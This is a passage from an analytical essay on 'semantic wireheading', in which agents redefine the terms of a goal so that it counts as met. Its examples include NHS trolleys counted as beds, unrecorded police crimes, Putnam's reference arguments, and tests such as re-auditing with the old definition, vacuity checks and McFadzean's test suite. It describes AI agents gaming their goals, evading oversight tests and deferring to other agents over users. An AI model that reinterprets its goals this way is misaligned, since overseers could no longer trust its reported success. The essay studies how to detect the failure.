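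Kruger and Dunning (1999) offer another explanation, which doesn't depend on definitions. They argue that people who are bad at something often lack the skill to notice, and that this partly explains why the average person claims to be above average. A bad driver would then misjudge himself even by criteria that everyone accepted, just as a robot with a smeared lens would miss dust however its owner defined "dirt". According to Behavioral Scientist, clarifying what a trait means "substantially reduces" people's tendency to place themselves above others. This is compatible with both explanations, since lack of skill could account for the tendency that remains.

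Reputation complicates this further. Someone might claim to be a good driver without believing it, and strict criteria make an empty boast easier to expose. Her self-rating could then fall because she had become more careful about what she told the experimenter, even though her private idea of a good driver had not changed.

### Trolleys, beds and corridors

From 2001, the English health department published yearly "star ratings" for the trusts that run hospitals and ambulances in the National Health Service (NHS). *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that poor results exposed managers to public shame and a greater risk of dismissal. One target required hospitals to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours. Patients often waited on trolleys, and one response was to put the trolleys in hallways and count them as "beds".

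Suppose a doctor decides at 8 p.m. to admit a patient, who then lies on a trolley in a hallway until a ward has room for her at 8 p.m. the next day. She has waited 24 hours for a bed, so the hospital has missed its target. But if the hospital counts the trolley as a bed from 7 a.m., it records a wait of 11 hours and meets the target. It has changed what "bed" means without getting her to a ward any sooner, which is semantic wireheading if the hospital believes its own figures.

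The evidence that this happened is thin. Bevan and Hood give it two sentences, based on a 2002 inspection of one trust, Surrey and Sussex. The Independent's *Hospitals pretend trolleys are beds* has named sources but no audit, and it describes a slightly different practice. Local health watchdogs said that hospitals were moving real beds into emergency departments because the official figures counted only patients on trolleys. Some patients then waited 50 or 60 hours on those beds. They were probably more comfortable than on a trolley, but they were no closer to getting a place on a ward. Stories of staff taking the wheels off a trolley and calling it a bed seem to be hearsay.

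National figures can't show how common any of this was. In February 2002, a health minister told Parliament that her department collected data on all waits for emergency admission to a bed, but not on whether the patients were on trolleys (Hansard, 2002). Her answer also casts some doubt on the watchdogs' explanation. By her description, a patient on a bed in the emergency department should still have counted as waiting until the hospital admitted them. So the loophole may have been in what counted as admission, rather than in the word "trolley".

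A related claim is that hospitals renamed their corridors as wards. *Damning report shows hospital trust's failures* (Laurance, 2002) describes the closest documented case, from an official inspection of the East Kent hospitals. Staff said that patients routinely spent up to two days in emergency department corridors. Someone had tacked letters to the walls to make spaces along the corridor look like bays for beds and disguise how long patients were waiting on trolleys. This is better evidence than the trolley stories because an inspectorate reported it about a named trust. But the letters marked bays, not wards, and the disguise suggests that somebody knew they weren't real bays.

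Most of the gaming that Bevan and Hood describe involved no change of meaning at all.

| What the trust did | Effect on patients | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Called trolleys in hallways "beds" | None | "Bed" covered more, so waits looked shorter |
| Recorded ambulance response times of 8 to 9 minutes as under 8 | None | The times were false |
| Kept patients in ambulances until the hospital could see them within four hours | They waited outside, and the ambulances couldn't answer other calls | The time outside didn't count |
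| Cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits | Some patients lost their operations | The results were accurate but untypical |
| Delayed follow-up eye appointments to see new patients sooner | 25 patients lost their sight over two years | The target didn't cover follow-ups |

The worst harm in the table happened at the eye clinic. Everyone there could have agreed on a fixed definition of "new patient", but that would not have helped, because the target left out the patients who went blind.

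Ambulance trusts may have had more room to reclassify. They had to reach 75% of "Category A" calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes. Bevan and Hood note that some trusts put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category, while others put in more than 50%. Suppose a trust reaches 30 of its 50 Category A calls in time, or 60%. If it reclassifies ten of the late calls as less urgent, it has reached 30 of 40 and meets the target without responding any faster. The range shows how much freedom trusts had in applying the term, though it doesn't show that any trust narrowed the category to meet the target.

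Nobody systematically audited the figures, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the reported improvement was real. Patient surveys provide a partial check. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96% of emergency patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in a survey said that they had. Reclassification could have contributed to the gap, but so could false records, disagreement about when the clock started, or patients' poor memories. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so waits probably did get shorter. To separate real improvement from the effect of changed definitions, an auditor would have had to apply the old definitions to the new cases.

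Hospitals have since begun to count corridor care itself. In March 2026, NHS England defined it as 45 minutes or more in a clinically inappropriate area (Paul, *Expert teams to be deployed to worst corridor care hospitals*). The government has promised to eliminate it by the end of the current Parliament. By this definition, corridor care affected an estimated 4.8% of emergency department attendances in May and June (Mansfield, *Why are patients being treated in hospital corridors in Wales*).

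Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026) records witnesses warning MPs that hospitals could get round the definition, for instance by keeping patients in ambulances, which would change where patients wait but not what "corridor care" means. The phrase "clinically inappropriate" is the part of the definition most open to reinterpretation because, unlike "45 minutes", it is imprecise. A hospital that fitted its corridor with curtains and call bells might decide that the corridor was now appropriate, and it might be partly right.

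### Crimes that police did not count

There are much better numbers on the police. *Crime Recording* (2014), a report by HMIC, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, covers all 43 regional forces. Inspectors checked a sample of 6,880 reported crimes against the national recording rules, so they applied one definition to every force, much as Dunning and colleagues made people use someone else's list.

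Inspectors found that police never recorded 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent crimes and 26% for sexual offences. The inspectors also checked two kinds of reclassification: recording a crime as the wrong type of offence, and cancelling a record on the grounds that no crime took place, which police call "no-criming". The table applies the inspectors' rates to 1,000 reported crimes, of which police would record 810.

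| What the police did | Rate that inspectors found | Out of 1,000 reported crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded the crime | 19% of reported crimes | 190 |
| Recorded it as the wrong type of offence | 4% of records reviewed | About 32 |
| Recorded it, then wrongly cancelled it | 664 of 3,246 cancellations reviewed | About 5 |

The last figure is rough. Police cancel 3.1% of the crimes they record, or about 25 out of 810, and the table assumes that a fifth of those cancellations are wrong, as in the inspectors' sample. That sample included many rapes and violent crimes, so the rate for all crimes could differ. Even so, the two kinds of reclassification account for only about one error in six, so relabelling doesn't explain most of the shortfall in the official figures.

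The 664 wrong cancellations were a small share, but they included more than 200 rapes and more than 250 violent crimes. Police are allowed to cancel a record if verified new information shows that no crime took place, which is like the cleaning robot learning that its dark patch was a knot in the wood. When they cancel one without such grounds, they change only the label, as the robot did when it decided that dust wasn't dirt. But an officer who misunderstood the rules would make the same mistake without changing his idea of a crime.

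Some of the 190 missing crimes may also involve a change of meaning. HMIC found that some forces investigated first and recorded later. The rule was roughly "if a victim reports a crime, record it", but these forces followed something like "if a victim reports a crime and we have confirmed it, record it". This has the same form as the robot's exemption for dormant rooms. However, the records don't show whether an officer left out a crime because he doubted the victim or because he forgot to enter it.

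HMIC blamed the failures mainly on poor supervision and ignorance of the rules. Inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation and found relatively little, although several forces admitted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. According to Public Sector Executive, HMIC surveyed more than 17,000 officers and staff, and 39% of those who made recording decisions reported performance and other pressures. Many made allegations, but nobody provided firm evidence.

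The direction of the errors might have helped to reveal the motive. Officers who didn't know the rules should sometimes have recorded events that weren't crimes, while officers under pressure to show low crime should mostly have left real crimes unrecorded. The 19% covers only crimes that police failed to record, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An auditor could measure how many events in a sample of recorded crimes weren't crimes, and compare that rate with the 19%.

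### Whose reading changed

With an institution, it can also be unclear whose understanding of a term has changed. Whoever put up the letters in East Kent probably knew that the bays were a corridor. A manager who saw only the waiting times may not have known, and a minister could have repeated the figures in good faith. All three could have kept using "bed" in its ordinary sense, with one of them deceiving the others. Yet the trust as a whole would have counted its target as met because "bed" had a broader meaning in its records than before. This fits the definition of semantic wireheading if the agent is the trust, but if the agents are the people who work there, it is a deception followed by some honest mistakes.

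The distinction affects which remedy would work. Bevan and Hood recommend random visits and more face-to-face scrutiny, partly because physical inspections had uncovered some of the gaming. Walking down the corridor would correct the minister's mistake, but the person who put up the letters would learn nothing new from it.

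## Whether structure alone can fix what a goal means

An inspector can check what a hospital counts as a bed because she already knows what a bed is. McFadzean wants conditions that an agent can meet without an inspector. McFadzean's *Candidate Semantic Invariants* lets an invariant refer to relations among the agent's predicates and rules, but not to particular things, such as humans, or to what a term really means. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether such relations can determine what words refer to. They were mostly thinking of scientific theories, but their arguments also apply to an agent whose goal is a sentence.

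### Putnam's cat on a mat

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that the words in a sentence can refer to different things without any change in when the sentence is true. His example is "a cat is on a mat" (reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, 2001). His method makes the new references depend on the situation (described in Abbott and Hauser, *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, 1995).

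| Situation | "Cat" now refers to | "Mat" now refers to | Old reading of "a cat is on a mat" | New reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat, and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True | True |
| A cat is on a mat, and no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Cherries | Quarks | False | False |

The last row can use any two kinds of thing where the first is never on the second, such as cherries and quarks. The actual world belongs in the first row, so under the new reading "cat" refers to cherries. Nobody could discover this by checking when the sentence is true, because it has the same truth value under both readings in every possible situation.

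We can do the same for a whole language if we reinterpret its predicates along with its names. Suppose a robot knows of three things, a crumb, a vase and a rug, and the crumb is on the rug.

| Word | Old reading | New reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Crumb" | The crumb | The vase |
| "Vase" | The vase | The rug |
| "Rug" | The rug | The crumb |
| "is dirt" | Applies to the crumb | Applies to the vase |
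| "is on" | Relates the crumb to the rug | Relates the vase to the crumb |

"Crumb is dirt" is still true, because "Crumb" now names the vase and "is dirt" now applies to the vase. "Vase is dirt" is still false, because "Vase" now names the rug. All 12 simple sentences in the language, three like "Crumb is dirt" and nine like "Crumb is on Rug", keep their truth values, and so does any sentence the robot builds from them with "not", "and" or "or". There are five such reshuffles with three things, and more than 3.6 million with ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* has a similar example, in which a four-year-old mixes up the names of three sprinters but still agrees with her aunt or uncle about which sentences are true.

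### When a different reading changes the goal

Suppose the robot's goal is "no dirt is on Rug". If the reshuffle carries over to every other situation, as Putnam's does, then "is on" relates the vase to the crumb exactly when the crumb is on the rug. This relation is strange but logically allowed. The robot still meets its goal by sweeping up the crumb, so the reshuffle has changed what its words refer to without changing the goal's satisfaction region.

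Ordinary language has milder cases. Abbott and Hauser point out that "someone is buying a car" and "someone is selling a car" are true in the same circumstances, so an agent told to bring about the first has the same job as one told to bring about the second. Putnam's permutation therefore creates a puzzle about what words refer to but does not by itself change an agent's goal.

A reading that agrees with the old one now but could later diverge is more dangerous. Suppose the names still refer to their usual objects, but "is on" relates the crumb to the rug when, and only when, the lamp is lit. The lamp is currently lit, so all 12 sentences still have the right truth values.

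| Is the crumb on the rug? | Is the lamp lit? | Goal under the ordinary reading | Goal under the lamp reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not met | Not met |
| Yes | No | Not met | Met |
| No | Yes | Met | Not met |
| No | No | Met | Met |

The room is now in the first row, where the readings agree. A robot with the lamp reading would switch off the lamp and leave the crumb.

### Newman's objection to Russell

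The mathematician Max Newman had made a related point in 1928 when he criticized Bertrand Russell. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell claimed that people can know only the structure of the external world. He used "structure" to mean the pattern that different relations can share. For example, a family tree and a company's chart of managers can have the same structure, even though being someone's mother is different from being someone's boss.

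Newman objected that a claim about structure alone conveys almost no information. Suppose someone claims that some relation links one thing to each of two others. In logic, any list of pairs counts as a relation, so pairing a teapot with the Moon and the same teapot with a bicycle is enough to make the claim true. Any three things would do, so the claim conveys only that at least three things exist.

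So the robot can always find a reading that makes its goal true. Suppose the three names stay fixed but "is dirt" and "is on" can mean anything. "Is dirt" could apply to any of eight sets of things, and "is on" could be any of 512 lists of pairs, which makes 4,096 readings. "No dirt is on Rug" is true under 1,728 of them, or 42%, whatever is actually on the rug. The robot would also have to stop asserting at least one of "Crumb is dirt" and "Crumb is on Rug", since together they contradict the goal. If its assertions only have to be consistent, it can do that too, and some reading will make everything it now asserts true.

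A camera removes much of this freedom. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) considers theories that keep the usual meanings of words for observations but replace each word for something unobserved with "some property or other". Such a theory is true if it gets the observations right and the world contains the right number of unobserved things. If "brown patch in the image" has a fixed meaning, the robot can't deny that it sees a brown patch. But "dirt" could still mean any property that fits what the robot sees, and the robot that stopped counting dust as dirt used this same freedom.

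Some philosophers defend Russell. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two versions of his view. In the first, people know only that some relations or other fit the pattern, which tells them just the number of things in the world. The second lets them know the pattern that particular relations actually form, which is a good deal more informative. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) also argues that Newman never showed claims about structure to be uninformative.

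Even if these defences succeed, they don't help much with goals. The five reshuffles of the crumb, the vase and the rug all preserve the full pattern. Someone who knew only that pattern would know that one of the three was dirt and lay on another, but not which one to sweep up.

### Which tests these arguments threaten

The arguments are a problem for any test of whether an agent means the right thing that looks only at how its terms relate to each other. A robot that had always used the lamp reading could have coherent rules. Its goal would not be vacuous, since only two of the four situations satisfy it. The refinement symmetry invariant, which concerns swaps of roles within the rules, couldn't show that the robot meant the wrong thing either.

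A test that compares an agent's earlier and later meanings does better. Suppose the robot starts with the ordinary reading and changes to the lamp reading. The second row of the lamp table, with the crumb on the rug and the lamp off, used to violate the goal and now satisfies it, so the ATI rejects the change, even though both readings are equally good logically.

But the ATI would also reject the reverse change, from the lamp reading to the ordinary one, just as it stopped the gas agent from dropping a mistaken precaution. Comparing meanings can show that an agent has changed what it counts as success, but not that the agent was right to begin with.

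Such a comparison also depends on matching old situations with new ones correctly. Suppose the robot needs one action to pick up or put down the crumb, and one to switch the lamp on or off. The four situations then form a pattern that stays the same if the crumb and the lamp trade places. A robot that matched situations by their pattern alone could pair the second row with the third, and the ATI would accept the lamp reading as no change. De Blanc's method has the same difficulty with two identical rooms. A designer could avoid this difficulty by using the same stretch of video to identify each situation before and after the change.

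Tests that involve someone else's contact with the world largely avoid this problem. An inspector who looks at the rug will see the crumb, whatever the robot means by "on". The theorem about natural latents also avoids it, because it starts from two parts of the world that both agents share. A reading that agrees with the original in every possible situation requires the same actions from the agent, so no test needs to detect it.

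### Lewis's natural properties

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagines an ideal theory that is consistent, simple and right about every observation. If the world has enough parts, we can pair them with the things in a model of the theory, and the theory is true if its terms refer to those parts. He concludes that it makes no sense to suppose an ideal theory might really be false.

David Lewis thought this conclusion so incredible that the argument for it had to contain a mistake. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he compares it to a joke about a theorist who dismisses a counterexample because he intended his words to have no counterexamples. An agent that takes its goal to mean whatever it has already achieved would be seriously doing what the theorist does in the joke.

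Lewis traces the mistake to the idea that people can define all their words at once. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because "murder" already means something. If every word got its meaning this way, from the requirement that the speaker's whole theory be true, there would be no established words to start from, and almost any consistent theory would be true of almost any world. So something other than the theory must limit what words can refer to.

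Lewis proposes that nature itself makes some things and classes more eligible than others to be what a word refers to. Pieces of gold have something in common, and so do spheres, but the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe form an object only in a very thin sense. On his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between natural referents and true beliefs. Philosophers often call this idea "reference magnetism".

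This gives a good reason to reject the lamp reading, because being on something is a far more natural relation than one that holds only between the crumb and the rug, and only while a lamp is lit. It would also help the diamond agent, since carbon is a more natural class than carbon and silicon together. But it doesn't help much with dust. Crumbs, dust and mud belong together mainly because people don't want them on the floor, and crumbs and mud alone are no less natural a group. So naturalness rules out bizarre readings, but it is less useful against the slightly too convenient ones that semantic wireheading will usually involve.

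Lewis accepts that some words will stay indeterminate, and mentions Newton's "mass", an example from the philosopher Hartry Field. In relativity, the word could refer to either rest mass or relativistic mass. An object with a rest mass of 1 kg that moves at 60% of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. An agent with the old goal "keep every object under 1.1 kg" would succeed if the goal refers to rest mass and fail if it refers to relativistic mass, and there is a good case that both quantities are natural.

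McFadzean could not adopt this solution, because *Candidate Semantic Invariants* rejects any invariant that relies on real divisions in nature. Putnam also disliked such divisions and called Lewis's elite classes "spooky". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover such properties. The philosopher of science van Fraassen thinks that Putnam's argument gets something right, but that people can avoid its conclusion without any such metaphysical assumption.

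### Causes, and whether they are just more theory

According to causal theories of reference, by contrast, a word refers to a thing because that thing has helped to cause people's use of the word, as cats have helped to cause talk of cats. The robot's word "dirt" would refer to crumbs, dust and mud because they set off its dirt detector. Quarks and cherry trees would then be poor candidates for what the word refers to.

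Putnam's 1977 reply was that how "causes" refers to one relation is as puzzling as how "cat" refers to cats. Suppose the robot accepts the sentence "'dirt' refers to whatever causes my detector to fire". A reshuffle reassigns "causes" and "refers" along with every other term, and the sentence stays true. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) explains how Putnam used the same reply against any account of why one reading is preferable to another, on the grounds that the account is "just more theory" and needs interpreting too.

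Lewis and Michael Devitt answer that this confuses a constraint with a description of it. The constraint is that the robot's words must actually stand in the right causal relation to things. Reinterpreting a sentence about causation so that it comes out true doesn't satisfy that constraint.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that Lewis is right. Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have since defended more sophisticated versions of the argument, but whether these succeed is an open question. Putnam himself gave up the argument. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, he wrote in 2015 that "'Realism and Reason' was wrong", because truth is not the same as what people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions.

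Putnam's reply is still a useful warning for anyone designing an agent. If the designer writes "by 'dirt', understand whatever your camera detects as dirt" into the robot's instructions, the robot has to interpret "detects", and it can choose a convenient meaning for that word as it can for any other. For that robot, the instruction really is just more theory. A wire from the camera to the dirt counter is more like the lead, since it carries the same signal however the robot interprets "wire".

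Even a wire controls only what it is connected to. Like the separate box on the wall, it can fix the count but not the concept of dirt the robot uses to plan.

### McFadzean's dilemma about true meaning

The last theorem in *Failure Theorems* is supposed to rule out all these replies. It concerns proposals that keep a goal stable by appealing to what its terms truly mean or really refer to. McFadzean argues that such a meaning must lie either outside or inside the agent's way of carrying meanings from one model to the next. If it lies outside, it is an authority, which his project excludes, and if it lies inside, it reduces to his two structural invariants. He concludes that every such proposal brings in a "privileged anchor", a term whose meaning is fixed by decree.

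Causal contact with the world doesn't seem to fit either description. Suppose two robots, identical down to their programs, memories and camera images, start work in identically furnished houses, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. For each robot, "the floor" refers to the floor in its own house, so sweeping the floor in Leeds does nothing for the Lyon robot's goal. This difference can't come from anything inside the robots, because they are identical. Putnam (1973) similarly argued that two people in identical psychological states can mean different things.

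Light reflects off the floor in Leeds and reaches the robot's lens. This link also isn't an authority in any ordinary sense, because nobody has issued an instruction and the robot doesn't defer to anyone's judgement.

McFadzean could answer that he uses "authority" to mean anything outside the agent that limits how it interprets its terms. That would make the theorem true, but only by stretching the word. It would also remove the reason for objecting to authorities. An agent may have good reasons for not wanting its goals to depend on somebody's orders, but those reasons don't apply to goals that depend on light.

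He could instead accept the link as an anchor and say that his rules exclude it. The theorem would then show only that his framework doesn't allow causal contact, not that such contact can't stabilize a goal. In *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, he accepts that an anchor in the outside world can stabilize one. *Candidate Semantic Invariants* even permits anchoring that is "relational and conditional". A causal link is a relation and holds only under certain conditions, so on a generous reading the framework allows it. But neither of his two invariants mentions a causal link.

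Causal contact is still not enough to fix what a word refers to. Dust affects the light, the light affects the lens and the lens affects the image, so "dirt" has causal links to all of them. A theory of reference has to explain why the word refers to the dust and not to the image. This is close to the problem Cohen and colleagues raised about telling a message from what it is about. A brown shadow can also set off the detector without being dirt.

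Causal contact doesn't prevent a goal from loosening either. When the robot stops counting dust as dirt, its narrower use of "dirt" is still causally connected to crumbs and mud. That connection helps explain how both uses of the word refer to things on the floor, but someone still has to notice that the narrower one leaves out dust.

### Words learned from text

Language models make the question harder, because a model trained only on text has never received camera images of a floor. It may still have an indirect link to dust, because people saw dust and wrote about it, and the model learned from their writing. Philosophers disagree about whether this link is enough for the model's words to refer to things in the world, which is the question in the title of *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023).

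*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against making the conditions too easy to meet. Putnam thought that a speaker also needs certain intentions, such as the intention to use "water" for the same stuff as other speakers do. Whether a language model can have such intentions is controversial. The paper suggests that an inherited link may not be enough unless learning or selection has also given the model functions that involve the world, and it calls for experiments on whether models can defer to people about what words mean.

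An agent that works through a command line has some direct contact with the things its words refer to. If it sends a request to a server, the server either responds or doesn't, so the agent's use of "server" depends partly on servers. "Authorized" is different, because no signal from a machine amounts to permission unless people have agreed that it does. To use the word correctly, the agent has to mean what its user means by it. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have deferred in this way to other agents rather than to the user.

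## What the cases share, and tests that could detect the failure

Noticing that an agent has started to accept what it used to reject doesn't require a full theory of reference. The cases differ in which term changed meaning, whether anything in the world changed too, and how the change in meaning came about.

| Case | What the agent reinterpreted | Did the world change too? | How the change came about | Evidence |
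|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that tags rooms "dormant" | "Dusty" | No | Chosen | An example that a reader can check by hand |
| Agents with a delusion box | Nothing, because their goals were always about observations | Only what they observed | Chosen | Arguments about idealized agents |
| Agent that wants diamond | "Carbon" | No | Learned | A thought experiment, and a program for a simpler case |
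| Robot that disowns its arm | "I" | No | Chosen | A thought experiment |
| Language models with a constitution | In some cases, what a principle required | Yes, their answers changed | Selected by training | One run per setting, on one small model |
| Hospital that calls a trolley a bed | "Bed" | No | Chosen | Two sentences about one trust |
| Robot with the lamp reading | "Is on" | The lamp went off, but the crumb stayed | Stipulated | A logical argument |

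In every case except the delusion box, a standard gives one verdict at first and a different verdict later on the same kind of situation. The motive for the change is harder to find. A hospital manager who calls a trolley a bed presumably has a reason, but training can change how a language model reads a principle without the model deciding anything. A test for why an agent changed its standard would therefore be of little use on a trained system. Most proposed tests examine verdicts, predictions or the rules themselves.

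### Scoring the new situation by the old meaning

The most direct test is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a hospital reports 20 patients waiting on trolleys one winter and 7 the next. An auditor walks round in the second winter with the first winter's definition and counts 15. The reported fall of 13 then has two parts:

20 − 7 = (20 − 15) + (15 − 7) = 5 + 8

Of the reported fall of 13, five patients are no longer on trolleys, and the other eight are left out only because the definition of "trolley" is now narrower. If the auditor had counted 24 patients, the reported fall would still be 13, but the new definition would have removed 17 patients from the figures, and four more patients would have been waiting than before.

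The auditor could also score the first winter by the new definition, and the answer might differ. Suppose the new definition excludes any trolley with a curtain around it. Four of the 20 trolleys in the first winter had curtains, so the new definition would have given 16. The change in meaning then accounts for 20 − 16 = 4 of the fall, and changes in the world account for 16 − 7 = 9. The extra four come from new curtains, which are a real change in the world but count as progress only under the new definition. If the hospital's target dates from before the definition changed, the auditor should use the old definition.

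A count can also fall because the agent has corrected a mistake. Suppose the cleaning robot's dirt count drops from six to two after it sweeps up one crumb, learns that one dark patch is a knot in the wood, and stops counting two specks of dust as dirt. Recounting with the old meaning and old beliefs gives five, and recounting with the old meaning and new beliefs gives four. So sweeping accounts for one of the four items removed from the count, the corrected belief for another, and the change of meaning for the remaining two. Without the second recount, the correction about the knot would be mistaken for a change of meaning.

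This test detects the failure in the trolley, dormant-room and dust cases. It also detects it in the robot that stopped counting its arm as part of itself, if there is a record of what each part of the robot did. The police inspectors did something similar when they applied one set of recording rules to every force, although they measured a gap at one date, not a change over time. For language models, Howe and Carroll used a small monitor as the auditor, a copy of the model from before its extra training.

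The test misses the delusion box because the fake observations satisfy the old meaning as well as any other, so the auditor has to check the world herself. The test also misses harm that the old meaning never covered, such as the delayed follow-up appointments at the eye clinic. When it finds a change of meaning, it doesn't show whether the change was justified, so it gives the same result for the gas agent that learned to ignore coffee and the robot with its tags. It also needs an old meaning that still applies. After the discovery of nuclei, the diamond agent's old meaning of "carbon" scores every possible situation at zero, so an auditor who kept using it would attribute any later success entirely to the change of meaning.

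### Rules that a system meets too easily

When nobody has kept the old meaning, a tester can still check whether the present rule makes any difference. Engineers who check chips and software already do this. In model checking, a program works through everything a model of a system could do and reports whether the system always meets a stated rule. According to *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, most of these tools give a counterexample when the answer is "no" but no such evidence when it is "yes".

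A system can pass a check without ever doing what the check is meant to test. *LASA* (2025), a paper on getting language models to write security rules for chips, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", a rule that a system meets if nobody ever sends it a request. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for rules that hold and would still hold if they were stricter. They credit Beer and colleagues with the first efficient method, which covered a restricted set of rules, and Kupferman and Vardi with extending it to more expressive ones.

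The tester replaces one part of the rule with "true" or "false", whichever makes the rule harder to meet, and reruns the check. If the system still passes, that part had no effect on the result. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) points out that one extra run is enough if the part occurs only once in the rule.

Three robots in a building with ten dusty rooms have the rule "if a room is dusty and active, sweep it". The idle robot tags all ten rooms dormant and sweeps none. The selective robot tags nine dormant and sweeps the tenth. The thorough robot also tags nine dormant, but sweeps all ten. All three meet the rule. The table shows what happens when a tester makes the rule stricter.

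| Replacement | Stricter rule | Idle robot | Selective robot | Thorough robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sweep it" becomes false | No room is both dusty and active | Still passes | Fails | Fails |
| "Active" becomes true | Sweep every dusty room | Fails | Fails | Still passes |
| "Dusty" becomes true | Sweep every active room | Still passes | Still passes | Still passes |

A vacuity checker warns wherever a robot still passes. The top row flags the idle robot, whose rule never required it to do anything. It misses the selective robot, which escaped nine-tenths of its work but swept one room. The bottom row flags all three robots only because every room happened to be dusty.

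The middle row is the most useful, but a tester looking for excuses has to interpret its warnings in reverse. The checker warns about the thorough robot, for which the tag is harmless and unnecessary, but doesn't warn about the selective robot, which passes only because of the tag. The tester should therefore list the conditions that a pass depends on. The list would include "active" for the selective robot and "toxic" for the gas agent. The method can't determine which of the two is a good reason, but a person can check a short list of conditions much faster than everything a robot has done.

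False alarms are a known problem in engineering too. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, mentions reports that verifiers don't regard every vacuity as a problem. Some definitions of vacuity also need slow algorithms, so an engineer may wait a long time for a result that doesn't interest her. *LASA* restates the main results on running time. The standard method's time grows roughly with the time for one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the rule. When a part occurs several times in a rule, deciding whether it matters can be co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

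A tester can even check rules for vacuity without examining the system they apply to. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* treats vacuity as a measure of the quality of the set of rules itself. For example, if one rule forbids a robot to label any room active and another tells it to sweep every room that is dusty and active, the second rule has no effect in any building. An owner could check a proposed change this way before the robot acted on it.

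*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* also discusses vacuous failure, where a system breaks a rule no matter what some part of the rule requires. Checking for this detects the problem with the diamond agent, which the auditor's test could not handle. Suppose the goal is "there is at least one indivisible carbon atom with four carbon neighbours". In the new physics no atom is indivisible, so the goal fails even if the tester removes the condition about neighbours. The arrangement of the atoms no longer affects the result, which is a sign that "carbon" needs a new interpretation.

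### The Axionic test suite

The engineers' methods were for badly written rules. In *Adversarially Testable Properties of Reflective Agency Kernels* (listed in the study notes as *Kernel Formal Properties*), McFadzean (2025) proposes six tests for agents that might reinterpret their goals. Three of the tests are directly relevant to the cases here.

The goal-laundering test covers only easy readings that worsen prediction, so whether it applies to the dormant rooms depends on how the tester measures prediction. McFadzean allows several measures, including the log score, which is higher when a model gave high probability to what happened, and minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a model plus the number needed to encode the data with its help. The tags don't change the log score, so by that measure the reading isn't worse and the test doesn't apply. But tagging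 100 rooms at random adds about 100 bits to the model and doesn't shorten the encoded data, so by description length the reading is worse and the robot should refuse it.

Measuring description length doesn't fix the test in general. "Crumbs or mud" is shorter than "crumbs, dust or mud", so a robot that stops counting dust has, if anything, improved its score. The test detects agents that deceive themselves about the facts in order to feel successful, and it detects clutter if the tester penalizes it. It misses the dust robot, which believes nothing false and has shortened its list.

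In the relabeling test, the tester renames things without changing how they relate and checks that the agent still ranks its actions in the same order. This would be easy to try on a language model. One prompt could say "contact only authorized servers" and define an authorized server as one on the user's list. Another could replace "authorized" with an invented word and keep the same definition. If the agent contacted an unlisted server under the first prompt but not the second, it had used a meaning of "authorized" other than the one it was given.

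An agent that consistently uses a convenient reading of its goal will pass the relabeling test. The dust robot leaves the dust whatever anyone calls the rooms, and the permutations that Putnam used preserve structure by design. The test also applies only to relabelings that preserve "goal-relevant structure", so the robot that counted crumbs on odd days and piles on even days could avoid it by claiming that its two models have no proper match. McFadzean says the agent must then stop evaluating instead of letting its goal drift. That is safe, but the robot would stop cleaning whenever it switched to a model that it couldn't match to the previous one.

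In the indexical swap, the tester duplicates the agent, exchanges "me" and "the other one", and checks that the agent's valuations stay the same. A robot that would excuse a broken vase because a copy of it did the damage fails this test. A robot that discounts all its copies equally passes, even if it sends out so many that it treats any single vase as negligible. The test also misses the disowned arm and Armstrong's subagent, since neither is a duplicate of the robot. It may also be too strict for ordinary work. A robot in Leeds might care more about its own floor than about its twin's floor in Lyon. If the swap changes which floor "my floor" refers to, that robot would seem to fail, unless its owner had written the address into the goal.

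The other three tests are less directly related to the problem. In one, an agent considers a change to itself that would remove its constraints. It must treat the value of that change as undefined rather than very low, since a large enough reward could outweigh a low value. This doesn't cover an agent that reinterprets a rule, because that agent leaves the rule in place. Another test checks whether special treatment for the agent can be hidden in arguments about equivalence. In the last, the agent learns that it has been using a poor proxy for its goal, and it passes if its interpretation moves "toward truth anchoring". The tester must know which interpretation is closer to the truth, but McFadzean elsewhere rejects any invariant that depends on what terms really mean.

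McFadzean's paper also charts which properties existing alignment methods violate. Training on human preferences, for instance, supposedly violates the property behind the goal-laundering test. The notes include no runs that support these claims, and they list the test code among the things still to be written. According to the notes, an agent could also pass every test and still fail once in use.

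### What a ban on new symmetries adds

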